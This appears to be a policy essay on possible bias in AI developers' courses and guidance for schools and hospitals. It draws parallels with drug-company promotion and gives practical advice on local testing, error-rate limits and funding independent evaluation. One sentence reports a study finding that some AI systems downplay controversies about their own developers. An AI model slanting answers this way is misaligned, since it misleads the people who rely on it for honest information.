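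In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, a kind of product many teachers use. Workado had advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but the commission said it was 53% accurate on general writing in independent tests, barely better than chance.

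## How far the comparison with medicine holds

The history of drug company courses is useful to a school or hospital only if AI guidance works in roughly the same way. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Developers gain when institutions use more AI.
2. Their guidance reaches institutions by the routes that drug companies used.
3. In medicine, those routes moved practice towards the sponsor's product, sometimes against the evidence.
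4. AI has no stronger safeguard than medicine had.

If all four premises are true, institutions should expect AI developers' guidance to be biased towards more use of the product, as drug companies' guidance was. Each premise has exceptions, which help buyers see which advice to doubt.

### What developers gain

The Spanish bank BBVA is an example of use leading to sales. According to OpenAI, the bank gave ChatGPT to 11,000 employees, more than 80% of whom used it daily, and then decided to extend it to all 120,000. The two companies also agreed to work together on training.

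Some guidance directly recommends more AI use. *The Path to AI Fluency* (2026), by Google and the polling firm Ipsos, calls getting every employee to use AI in their daily work "the essential first step", but some employees may have no daily task that suits it.

A drug company earns money on every pill, but a developer that sells subscriptions doesn't gain from every extra message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licence costs $25 a month and each message costs the developer 2 cents to answer. The developer makes $21 a month on an employee who sends 200 messages and loses $15 on one who sends 2,000. It does best if every employee has a licence and uses it just enough for the employer to renew. A developer that charges by the message, however, wants as many messages as possible.

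Pricing therefore affects which advice is suspect. A subscription seller's advice on how many licences to buy deserves doubt, but its tips on short prompts and small models may be quite reliable, because economical use saves the seller money. However, some developers may accept losses on heavy users for years if they expect costs to fall or customers to find it hard to leave.

### Routes into schools and hospitals

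Opioid makers gave money to pain societies, the hospital accreditor and the federation of state medical boards. AI developers fund the teachers' union's academy, belong to the Coalition for Health AI and write courses for the British government. They also make sales visits. The Next Web's *How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI came to shape what US children learn*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, describes Microsoft staff presenting Copilot to about 200 teachers in Manhattan in 2025. The teachers practised using it to write emails to parents.

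State guidance for schools is a less visible route for developers' influence. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compared documents from 35 states and Puerto Rico and found that 28 of the 36 cite TeachAI, a non-profit that Code.org helped to launch. TeachAI wrote its toolkit with Code.org, which technology companies fund, and Digital Promise, which receives money from Google's charitable arm. Wyoming's guidance copies TeachAI's template word for word under the state's name, and Utah and West Virginia adapted it.

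But this doesn't show that companies are steering the states. Memon and colleagues suspect that corporate influence matters less than short-staffed agencies borrowing from organisations they regard as expert. Of the named contributors whose employers are known, 71% worked for schools, districts or state education departments. Nearly all the documents also cover privacy and algorithmic bias, which a seller would have little reason to stress. The documents are weaker on whether schools need AI at all. Most promote "personalised learning" without clearly defining it, and Memon and colleagues want future editions to give more thought to why schools should use AI.

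The most consistent medical evidence concerns personal payments to doctors, such as lunches and speaking fees from drug companies. Such payments seem to be missing from the AI cases, where money and free services went mainly to organisations. The comparison therefore depends more on the medical evidence about courses and guidelines, which is weaker.

The buyers also differ. A doctor prescribes for one patient at a time, while a school district chooses for thousands of pupils, often through a committee with a budget and a contract. One member's enjoyment of a training day should matter less in that setting. But hospitals also choose which drugs to stock, and in the Cleveland study, doctors who had taken a company's money to attend a symposium were more likely to ask the hospital to stock its drugs. After a district signs a contract, each teacher still decides, task by task, whether to use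 the chatbot. No committee reviews those decisions, and prompt guides and courses influence them.

### Does training change what people do?

Most studies of drug company influence are observational, and companies target doctors who are already likely to prescribe their drugs. Better evidence comes from Avorn and Soumerai's randomised trial, in which independent pharmacists copied the sales visit and changed what doctors prescribed. Sales representatives' own visits probably change prescribing too. Evidence that sponsored guidance went against the science comes from individual cases, such as gabapentin for bipolar disorder, and nobody knows how typical they are.

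Research on AI training is more recent, and little of it compares one provider's course with another's. *Training for Technology* (Chen and Bao, 2026), a randomised experiment with 164 law students, found that about ten minutes of training raised the share who used a chatbot in an exam from 26% to 41%. Trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than students who had access to the chatbot without training. The grade gain seems to have come mainly from more students using the tool, though the estimates are imprecise.

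Training not run by an AI company can also increase use. Paris, Labetoulle and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative European Evaluation Report*, evaluated a course funded by the European Commission that education ministries and research centres ran in 2022–23. They randomly assigned schools to take it immediately or later. Teachers' use of AI rose by 0.42 standard deviations in Italy. The estimates for France (0.34) and Slovenia (0.28) were not statistically significant, but all three are compatible with a single effect of about 0.35. The course did not significantly increase more-than-weekly use of AI in any country. Because an independent course may have the same effect, a rise in use after a company's course is not evidence of bias.

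Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers and concluded that employers' encouragement and training boost the use of chatbots, but firms that offer training may already have keener staff. Google's *AI's potential to tackle the UK's productivity puzzle* reports larger effects from the company's own pilots with 1,700 people in Britain, where a few hours of training as much as doubled daily use. CNN (2025) reported that workers could save an average of 122 hours a year. AI use was spreading anyway, so only a comparison with similar untrained workers could show how much of the increase came from the training.

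The closest thing to a test of a seller's training is *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro et al., 2026), a trial registered in May. The researchers planned to randomly assign about 10,000 employees of a large European bank to training, email nudges, both or neither. Three of the investigators work for OpenAI and three for BBVA. The main outcome is the number of messages employees send to OpenAI's tools. The researchers also planned to track OpenAI's share of all AI messages, which would show whether the training favours one brand, much as Bowman and Pearle tracked Procardia's share of prescriptions. But the plan includes no independent course for comparison and no test of whether employees catch errors.

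Nobody has yet shown that developers' guidance distorts institutions' decisions about AI. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn against waiting for proof before requiring transparency, because proof is harder to get without it. They also note that the tobacco industry used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Their argument is a good reason to make companies publish who paid for a course and what its evaluation found. It doesn't show that the courses are slanted, and banning them would require much better evidence.

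### What buyers can check for themselves

AI buyers can find some product flaws more easily than doctors can. A doctor can't tell from a few patients whether a drug lowers the death rate by a few percentage points, but a teacher can give a chatbot 20 questions and spot wrong answers the same afternoon. Competing developers also have a reason to expose each other's weaknesses, and some publish unfavorable findings about their own models.

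Each of these safeguards has gaps. A quick test shows errors in a chatbot's answers but not its effects on people. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a ten-week trial in Turkey, covering 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils, that gave randomly chosen teachers a ChatGPT-based assistant. Average exam results did not change, but pupils found their lessons less interesting and enjoyable. Exam results did fall for teachers whose pupils already had lower marks. A teacher trying the assistant for an afternoon could not have predicted either effect.

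Competitors mostly check claims about which product is better. OpenAI and Google can each point out the other's errors, but neither gains from a finding that a school needs no chatbot. Competition may therefore balance out bias towards particular brands, as it partly did with drug companies' payments to doctors, but leave a shared bias towards using AI.

Tests also go out of date when developers replace their models. The guidance can be hard to date because 72% of the state documents that Memon and colleagues studied have no version history. Outside researchers help, but Bosten and Kleinberg found that many have ties to the industry.

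Unlike a drug, an AI product can also give buyers biased information about its own developer. A head teacher might ask a chatbot whether its developer is trustworthy, and *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) found that some AI systems downplay controversies about their creators. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules for their models forbid this favouritism, but a buyer can't easily tell whether a particular answer follows them.

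Medicine's formal safeguards were stronger than AI's are now. Regulators approved drugs and their labels, and trained professionals chose among them, yet sponsored guidance still promoted doubtful uses. AI buyers can detect factual errors more easily than doctors could detect a useless drug, so a developer has less room to mislead them about accuracy. That advantage doesn't extend to judging whether to use AI, how much to use it or what it should replace. On those decisions, buyers should expect guidance to be biased as it was in medicine, though the size of the bias is unknown.

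### Too much distrust

Ignoring company guidance can also do harm. In Chen and Bao's experiment, students who had the chatbot without training did no better than students without a chatbot. If a developer had written the ten-minute training lesson, students at a university that refused it on principle would have scored about a third of a letter grade lower than they could have. Castleman and colleagues, who criticised the Labor Department's course in detail, still called it a useful start.

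Developers can also produce good research. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a preregistered trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classrooms. The researchers asked teachers to use Gemini, Google's chatbot, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Pupils gained 0.258 standard deviations in maths. The result deserves the same scrutiny as a drug company's trial, but dismissing it because of its funder would mean ignoring one of the few randomised tests of whether pupils learn more with AI. It doesn't contradict the Turkish trial, because the two trials differed in whether teachers or pupils used the tool.

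Guidance can also contain too many warnings. A company that worries about lawsuits has a reason to tell users to check everything. Suppose a hospital clerk has 30 minutes to check 60 letters drafted by AI, which is 30 seconds each if she checks them all equally. If the developer told her that errors were most common in drug doses, and ten letters contained doses, she could spend three minutes on each of those. The blanket warning is safer for the company, but the specific one would probably help her catch more of the dangerous errors.

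### A trial of sponsored courses

A direct test would randomly assign teachers to a sponsor's course, an independent course or no course. Existing trials include parts of this design. In *Demystifying AI*, Bagiati, Urrea and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned teachers in seven countries to one of five short courses, including Google's and Microsoft's. Teachers' reported comfort with AI tools rose by 30 to 50 percentage points. But every group took a course, about 40% to 60% of participants dropped out, and the outcomes were self-reported. MIT RAISE, a partner in the study, had helped create two of the courses.

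A better trial would assign each school as a whole to one of two courses, because colleagues share tips. All the schools would have the same chatbot, and the courses would be equally long and offer the same certificate. The researchers would choose a course that the sponsor already gives to the public, so that the sponsor couldn't prepare a more balanced one for the trial. They would also count how often each course mentions rival products or advises against using AI, as Bowman did for drug names.

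With teachers' consent, researchers would measure use of the chatbot from its records. To measure how well teachers catch errors, researchers would have to watch what teachers do. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which educators were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh mark if they thought it came from AI rather than a colleague.

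Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) planned a suitable test in *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* They would show teachers AI grading recommendations of varying strictness and measure how much teachers relied on them. Half of the teachers who started the course immediately would also get lessons on overseeing AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* applies a similar idea to doctors, some of whom received wrong diagnostic advice. The new trial should also include tasks that AI does badly, to see whether teachers decline to use it for them.

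The main outcome for schools should be pupils' exam results, which requires a large trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, researchers would need about 15.7/0.1², or 1,570, unrelated pupils in each. Pupils at the same school tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. If each school enters 100 pupils, and 5% of the variation in results lies between schools after adjusting for earlier marks, the required number rises by a factor of

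1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95.

That makes about 9,340 pupils, or 94 schools, in each group, and about 280 schools in all. A trial of this size is feasible, since Biehl et al. (2026) are running one on AI platforms with maths teachers in 400 Dominican schools (*The Impacts of AI Tools for Instruction on Learning*). The American Institutes for Research also plans a randomised trial of AI training that measures outcomes for teachers and pupils (*Teaching with AI*). An existing project of this size could test a sponsor's course by adding a group.

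The table shows how to interpret the main possible results.

| Sponsor's course compared with the independent one | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| More use, fewer errors caught, no better exam results | AI guidance has the tilt seen in medicine |
| More use and better exam results | The company's knowledge outweighs its interest |
| Similar on every measure, and both better than no course | Training matters more than who provides it |
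| Similar on every measure, and neither better than no course | Short courses have little effect, whoever writes them |

For clinicians, the final outcome should be how patients fare, and patients could help choose the measure, as Khan and colleagues suggest for medical AI generally. Updates to the chatbot during the trial would not spoil the comparison, because every group would get them at the same time. But the trial could not measure bias in which courses companies choose to fund, since it would compare only courses that already exist.

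## How institutions can use company guidance

Until somebody runs a trial like that, schools and hospitals have to decide how far to trust company guidance. They can sort a guide's advice by subject rather than accept or reject the whole guide.

### Sorting the advice

| Subject of the advice | What to do with it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How the product works, its settings and its known faults | Rely on it | The developer has seen the product fail more often than anyone else |
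| What happens to the data | Rely on it once it is in the contract | A company can rewrite a web page overnight |
| Accuracy, time saved and other performance claims | Check it on local cases | Results depend on the institution's own records, staff and pupils |
| Whether to adopt, how much to use, what counts as success | Decide without it | The developer earns more from some answers than from others |

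Institutions can trust that the faults a developer lists are real, since sellers have no reason to invent them. But the list may omit faults that nobody has reported. Advice on data can also leave out a condition, as Anthropic's first advice to teachers on pupils' records did, so institutions have another reason to get the terms in writing.

The definition of success is the easiest item to overlook. Many products come with a dashboard that counts active users and messages, and a school without its own measure will probably end up using those counts.

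The American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026) is a useful example for institutions learning to judge company guidance. Microsoft sponsored it, and one Microsoft employee joined the discussion among hospital leaders that fills most of its pages. The guide advises rural hospitals to test suppliers' claims, try a tool on a small scale first and revalidate every AI tool once a year. This advice does little to help Microsoft sell software, so a hospital can take it with some confidence.

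The guide also recommends moving from lists of "don'ts" to "clear safe-use pathways". A hospital should decide this for itself because it concerns how much to use AI. The recommendation may still be right. Jeremy Davis, who runs a hospital in Oregon, described making this change there, and his colleague Aaron Grigg warned that clinicians turn to unapproved tools when approval is slow.

### Six steps and what they cost

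After sorting the advice, an institution still has to check the performance claims and make decisions. Six steps can help, and each has a precedent in medicine. The costs are rough estimates for a single school or small hospital.

| Step | Medical precedent | Strength of the evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep sponsors out of decisions about content | Separating course money from course content | No direct test | A few hours of staff time, and perhaps the loss of a free course |
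| Find a source with no stake | Visits by independent educators | Strong, from randomised trials | A fee or a day's travel, if such a source exists |
| Write a list of unsuitable uses | Rules for guideline panels | Weak, from two editions of one guideline | Two or three meetings |
| Test locally | The second trial of Xigris | One clear case | Tens of hours of expert time |
| Review when the model changes | New editions of guidelines | Single cases | Part of the test again, each time |
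| Publish who paid | Registers of payments | Mixed, with small effects at best | Almost nothing |

Sponsors can take part in training without deciding its content. A developer's trainer can demonstrate the product and answer questions, provided that the school's own staff choose the topics and examples.

Similarly, Stanford University IT's *Vendor training* lists 31 free online courses and short walkthroughs, each with a note on how it applies at Stanford. In the note on planning a literature review, Stanford tells researchers to verify every citation in the library catalogue. In another, it warns that the code samples in a developer course won't run on Stanford's own system. Staff must also confirm that a technique follows the university's AI guidance before using it at work. Once someone had taken the courses, a school could write such notes for three or four of them in an afternoon.

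Stanford's list also shows how a choice of courses can favor some companies. Anthropic made 22 of the 31 items, and the other nine come from LinkedIn Learning, which Microsoft owns. OpenAI made none, although ChatGPT is one of the two main assistants that Stanford supports. Several of the courses cover more than one product, but a staff member who completes the list will practice mostly on Claude.

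Guidance from a source with no stake in the product is harder to find for AI than for drugs. Many American states borrowed from TeachAI's *AI Guidance for Schools Toolkit* (Yongpradit, Vachatimanont and colleagues, 2023), which lists none of its writers as working for an AI developer. But TeachAI (2024) thanks donors including Microsoft for taking part in its advisory committee and working groups, and its member organisations include OpenAI and Meta. TeachAI publishes this information, so a state that adapts the toolkit could easily include it in its own version. For a single school, the best available source may be a neighbouring school that has used the product for a year and took no money or free licences from the developer.

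The list of unsuitable uses should cover tasks where a mistake is hard to notice or would do harm before anyone caught it. The chair of the group that writes it should have no ties to a supplier, and enthusiasts can give evidence without having the final word. Given Grigg's warning, the list should be short and include an approved way to do each task it rules out.

Institutions can test products themselves without a research department. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, 2026) describes how McLeod Health, a group of seven hospitals in the Carolinas, chose an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Three doctors held 15 mock consultations with staff who played patients. The consultations included interruptions and contradictory relatives. Four suppliers' tools recorded the conversations, and the suppliers handed over the unedited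 notes immediately. Then 25 staff ranked the notes without knowing which company's tool had written them.

The later stages were less rigorous. McLeod chose the supplier whose notes ranked second for quality, because doctors and technical staff preferred its extra features and how it worked with the record software. That may well have been sensible, but the doctors and staff knew whose product they were judging. McLeod also set no target figure before its 90-day trial. Clinicians spent 28% less time on notes, but that figure comes from 23 of the 49 who joined, after McLeod left out light users and those without enough data. McLeod had also limited the trial to the 30% of doctors who were already quickest at paperwork. The supplier charged no usage fees during the trial, and invited Frost onto its advisory board after Frost had submitted the paper. An institution can avoid some of these doubts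 by writing down before a trial what result would make it stop.

A developer may replace the model several times between yearly reviews. The contract should therefore require the supplier to notify the institution of any change to the model or its instructions, and each notice should prompt a review. These reviews take much less work if the institution keeps the original test cases, because staff can run them on the new version.

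The record of who paid should include gifts in kind, such as free licences, staff time and discounts for early users. Healthcare Dive reported a Kaiser Permanente doctor's advice that small providers can get AI products by offering their facilities as test sites. Such a deal may be the only way a small clinic can afford the tool, but colleagues who read the clinic's favourable report should know about it. Disclosure can't replace the other steps, since advisers in the coin-jar experiment became more biased after disclosing their conflicts of interest.

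### A 90-bed hospital and its discharge summaries

Suppose the supplier of a hospital's record software offers an AI tool that reads the notes from a patient's stay and drafts the discharge summary, which tells the family doctor what happened and what to do next. The supplier's guide explains which notes the tool reads, states that its drafts are accurate, and recommends it for every discharge. The hospital can rely on the guide for which notes the tool reads, but it should test the drafts for accuracy and decide for itself whether to use the tool for every discharge.

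There is good independent evidence on a tool of this kind. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool made by Epic, which had no role in the study, at a Dutch university hospital with about 1,300 beds. Clinicians rated 292 AI drafts alongside the doctors' own summaries without knowing which was which, and the median total scores were the same. Two reviewers read each summary. Both trusted 249 of the AI drafts (85.3%) and both rejected nine (3.1%), while no doctor's summary was rejected by both. The main fault in the AI drafts was omission. Twenty scored badly for completeness, often because they left out part of the patient's treatment or the follow-up plan.

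The reviewers found no invented facts, but they worked without the patients' full records. They would have noticed an absurd statement but probably not a plausible wrong dose. Epic chose the model, which OpenAI has since superseded, and keeps the prompt secret, so another hospital can't tell how closely its own version would match the one studied. Rural patients may also differ from those in the study. The National Rural Health Association's policy paper (NRHA, 2025) describes them as often older and medically complex, and underrepresented in the data behind AI models.

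The 90-bed hospital therefore runs its own test. It first defines a serious error as one that could change a patient's treatment, such as a wrong dose or a missing follow-up scan. A doctor who treated the patient then checks each draft against the record, because a reviewer with only the record could miss a lot. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 consultations in which clinicians had edited an AI scribe's notes. They estimated that in more than 45% of the edited notes, the clinician had added something the model's input didn't support, such as an observation nobody had recorded. Most of the researchers work for Abridge, which sells AI scribes, but the finding doesn't promote its product.

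Expert checking is expensive, and *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* calls it prohibitively slow for routine use. In the study by Jeong and colleagues, nurse practitioners spent 22.5 hours on 75 judgements, or 18 minutes each. At that speed, 100 drafts would take 30 hours and 300 would take 90. Checking whole drafts might well take longer, because each judgement in the study concerned a single edit.

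Suppose the doctors check 100 drafts and find no serious errors. If the tool makes such an error in a share *p* of drafts, the chance of finding none in *n* drafts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who may be tempted to call an operation safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. For a test that finds exactly one error, Cook (2023) gives an approximate range of 0.1/*n* to 4.7/*n* in *First time seeing a rare event*. The last column below applies each upper limit to the hospital's 3,650 discharges a year.

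| Drafts checked | Serious errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Drafts with a serious error per year, at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3% | 110 |
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 37 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% | 172 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 57 |

If the tool made a serious error in one draft out of ten, the chance of finding none in 100 drafts would be about one in 38,000, so a hospital that finds none can rule out an error rate that high. The result would still be consistent with two serious errors a week, so the hospital can't conclude that they are rare enough to ignore.

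If ten of the 100 drafts concern people going to nursing homes, finding no errors in those ten is compatible with an error rate of up to 26% for such patients. The test also doesn't show whether the tool is better or worse than the hospital's doctors, who leave things out too. To find out, the hospital would have to mix in summaries written by doctors and check them the same way.

The limits in the table also assume that the checkers notice every serious error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of no harm to ask first how thoroughly the researchers looked. The hospital can measure how thoroughly its doctors check by planting ten known errors in practice drafts. If the doctors catch eight, the upper limit after 100 drafts with no serious errors found rises from 3% to 3.75% (3%/0.8).

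Doctors will correct many errors before a discharge summary is sent, but not all. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced left it in. Grigg suggests watching for doctors who sign drafts without changing anything, since they may not be reading them closely.

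After 100 clean drafts, the hospital could reasonably use the tool for straightforward discharges, with a doctor's review, and check ten more drafts every week. It would reach 300 checked drafts after another 20 weeks. But if the supplier changed the model in week 15, the count would have to start again, because the earlier drafts came from a different product.

### Sharing the tests

In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a commentary in *JAMA*, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) report that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. They ask whether it makes sense for thousands of hospitals to test the same products separately. State boards license doctors, so hospitals don't assess every doctor's competence from scratch, but no equivalent body exists for AI.

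Ten small hospitals could each check 30 drafts and together reach 300 in a few days. If they used the same version of the tool and the same definition of a serious error, and none found one, the average rate of serious errors across the group would probably be below 1%. One hospital could still have a higher rate. If the tool made serious errors in 5% of drafts at one hospital, perhaps because its notes were unusually patchy, that hospital would have a 21% chance of finding none in its 30. Pooling saves a great deal of work, but each hospital should keep checking a few drafts of its own.

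Some hospitals already share evaluations of suppliers informally. Iowa Specialty Hospital gets its record software through the University of Iowa's health system, and the hospital's chief executive says in the American Hospital Association's guide that it benefits from the university's evaluations. Such an arrangement can also limit a small hospital's choices. Grigg's hospital has a similar one, and the host system sometimes introduces tools without consulting it.

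The Health AI Partnership, which Duke University's health system helps lead, has a more formal version. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that started in 2024 and connects four community health centres and one community hospital with experts at larger institutions. Each site chose its own project. Two picked AI scribes, two picked tools from the supplier of their record software, and one picked an FDA-approved medical device. The experts hold monthly sessions on good practice and office hours for individual questions. Independent evaluators are studying the pilot, but Gulamali and colleagues had no results to report when they wrote.

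The experts at a larger institution may have interests of their own. One of the paper's many authors works for Epic, and the paper proposes suppliers and law firms as possible sources of help. According to DIHI (2026), the annual report of Duke's innovation institute, Duke also licenses Scout, its AI tool for searching patients' records, to other health systems. A health centre that asked Duke about such tools would be asking one of the sellers. Duke could avoid this conflict by leaving those questions to another member of the partnership.

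The Coalition for Health AI spent more than a year promoting a national network of private testing laboratories, then dropped the idea to focus on how hospitals govern AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. The Joint Commission's new certification doesn't replace that testing. It covers a hospital's governance and doesn't certify individual AI products, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, so a hospital could earn the certificate and still use a poor tool.

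One laboratory, at UMass Chan Medical School in Massachusetts, does test products, including AI used in doctors' continuing education, where this problem first arose. Its *AI-Enabled CME Assessment* describes a set of 25 written cases in adult primary care. Assessors look for clinical errors, poor use of evidence, and commercial influence or promotional bias. The findings apply only to the version and use tested, which is the right limit. But with only 25 cases, even a perfect result would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%. The report also goes to the applicant, usually the product's developer or operator, so a hospital that wanted to see it would have to ask.

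Schools can share tests more easily than hospitals because essays with the names removed are less sensitive than medical records. If five schools each supplied 20 marked essays, they would have 100 for testing an AI marking tool. Together, they could also test the tool on essays by pupils still learning English, since a single school might have too few of these pupils.

### Who should pay for independent guidance?

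Running such tests and writing them up takes money. The UMass laboratory started with $555,000 from the state of Massachusetts and $137,000 from private investors, according to MassTech, the state agency that awarded the grant. It also earns fees. Healthcare Innovation's *UMass Chan, Red Cell Partners Collaborate on AI Assurance* (2025) describes a two-year agreement under which Red Cell, an investment firm, sends the laboratory products from companies it backs and pays the cost of testing them. Charging only the cost is a useful restraint, but one of the laboratory's leaders said he hoped Red Cell would become a "feeder system" of AI companies, and a laboratory that needs those customers has a reason not to upset them. Three other sources of money would reduce that dependence.

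A levy on developers would resemble Italy's charge on drug companies' promotional spending, and it could be small. If a licence costs $25 a month, a 1% levy would raise $3 a year per licence, and 185,000 licences would raise as much as the state gave UMass. Developers might pass the cost on to schools and hospitals, but $3 a year per licence would hardly burden them. A more serious problem is that the advisers' income would rise with every licence sold, which would give them a secondary interest in adoption. A legislature could avoid this by fixing the total in advance and dividing it among developers according to their sales.

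Public funding has a good precedent. From 2010, the US government paid for regional centres that helped small practices choose and install electronic records. By 2014, 89% of the practices that took part had adopted all or some of the technology, compared with 58% of the others, according to Gulamali and colleagues. The practices that signed up may already have been keener to adopt it, and the figures measure only adoption. The main objection to public funding for AI advice is that governments often want more AI use as much as developers do. For example, MassTech's grant was partly meant to build up the state's health AI industry.

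A new federal fund also favours adoption. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the $50 billion Rural Health Transformation Program can pay for training and technical help with the "development and adoption" of technology, including AI. An adviser whose job is to help with adoption may find it awkward to recommend buying nothing. Gulamali and colleagues want officials to judge such programmes by safe and effective use instead of adoption rates, and expect good advice to stop some spending as well as encourage it.

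Schools and hospitals could also pay for advice together, as members of a consumers' association do. If 500 small hospitals each paid $2,000 a year, they would have $1 million for tests. But hospitals that paid nothing could still read the published results, so many would wait for others to join. Keeping the results private would solve this but would shut out the poorest hospitals. Members that had already bought a product might also prefer to hear that they had chosen well.

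A shared body also needs to keep sellers out. In 2025 a senior US health official called the Coalition for Health AI a potential "cartel" that could push start-ups to join, according to *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* (Becker's Hospital Review). That objection would be much weaker against an association made up only of buyers.

For small institutions, the most practical arrangement is probably a multi-year public grant that a buyers' association spends. The government would have no say over individual findings, and the poorest members wouldn't have to pay. The association would still have to persuade a legislature to renew the grant, possibly after publishing results it disliked.

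### Questions to ask

A school can ask these about any developer's course or guide:

- Does it ever recommend doing a task without the product?
- What result at the end of the year would make us stop, and have we written it down?
- If the free training ended next summer, would we still want the product?
- Which nearby school has used it without taking anything from the developer?

For a hospital, the details of the version and the test matter more:

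- Did the developer test the version we would run, on patients like ours?
- Does the contract oblige the supplier to tell us when the model changes?
- How many cases must we check before we could expect to see the error we fear most?
- Do the people checking the drafts know the patients?
- Which other hospitals use the same version, and will they share their counts?

Governments both take company guidance and pass it on, so they should ask:

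- Can the public read the terms on which a company supplied this course, including anything it gave free?
- Do we count a learner who decides not to use AI for a task as a success?
- Can a small school or rural hospital get advice from somebody we pay, and is that person free to recommend buying nothing?
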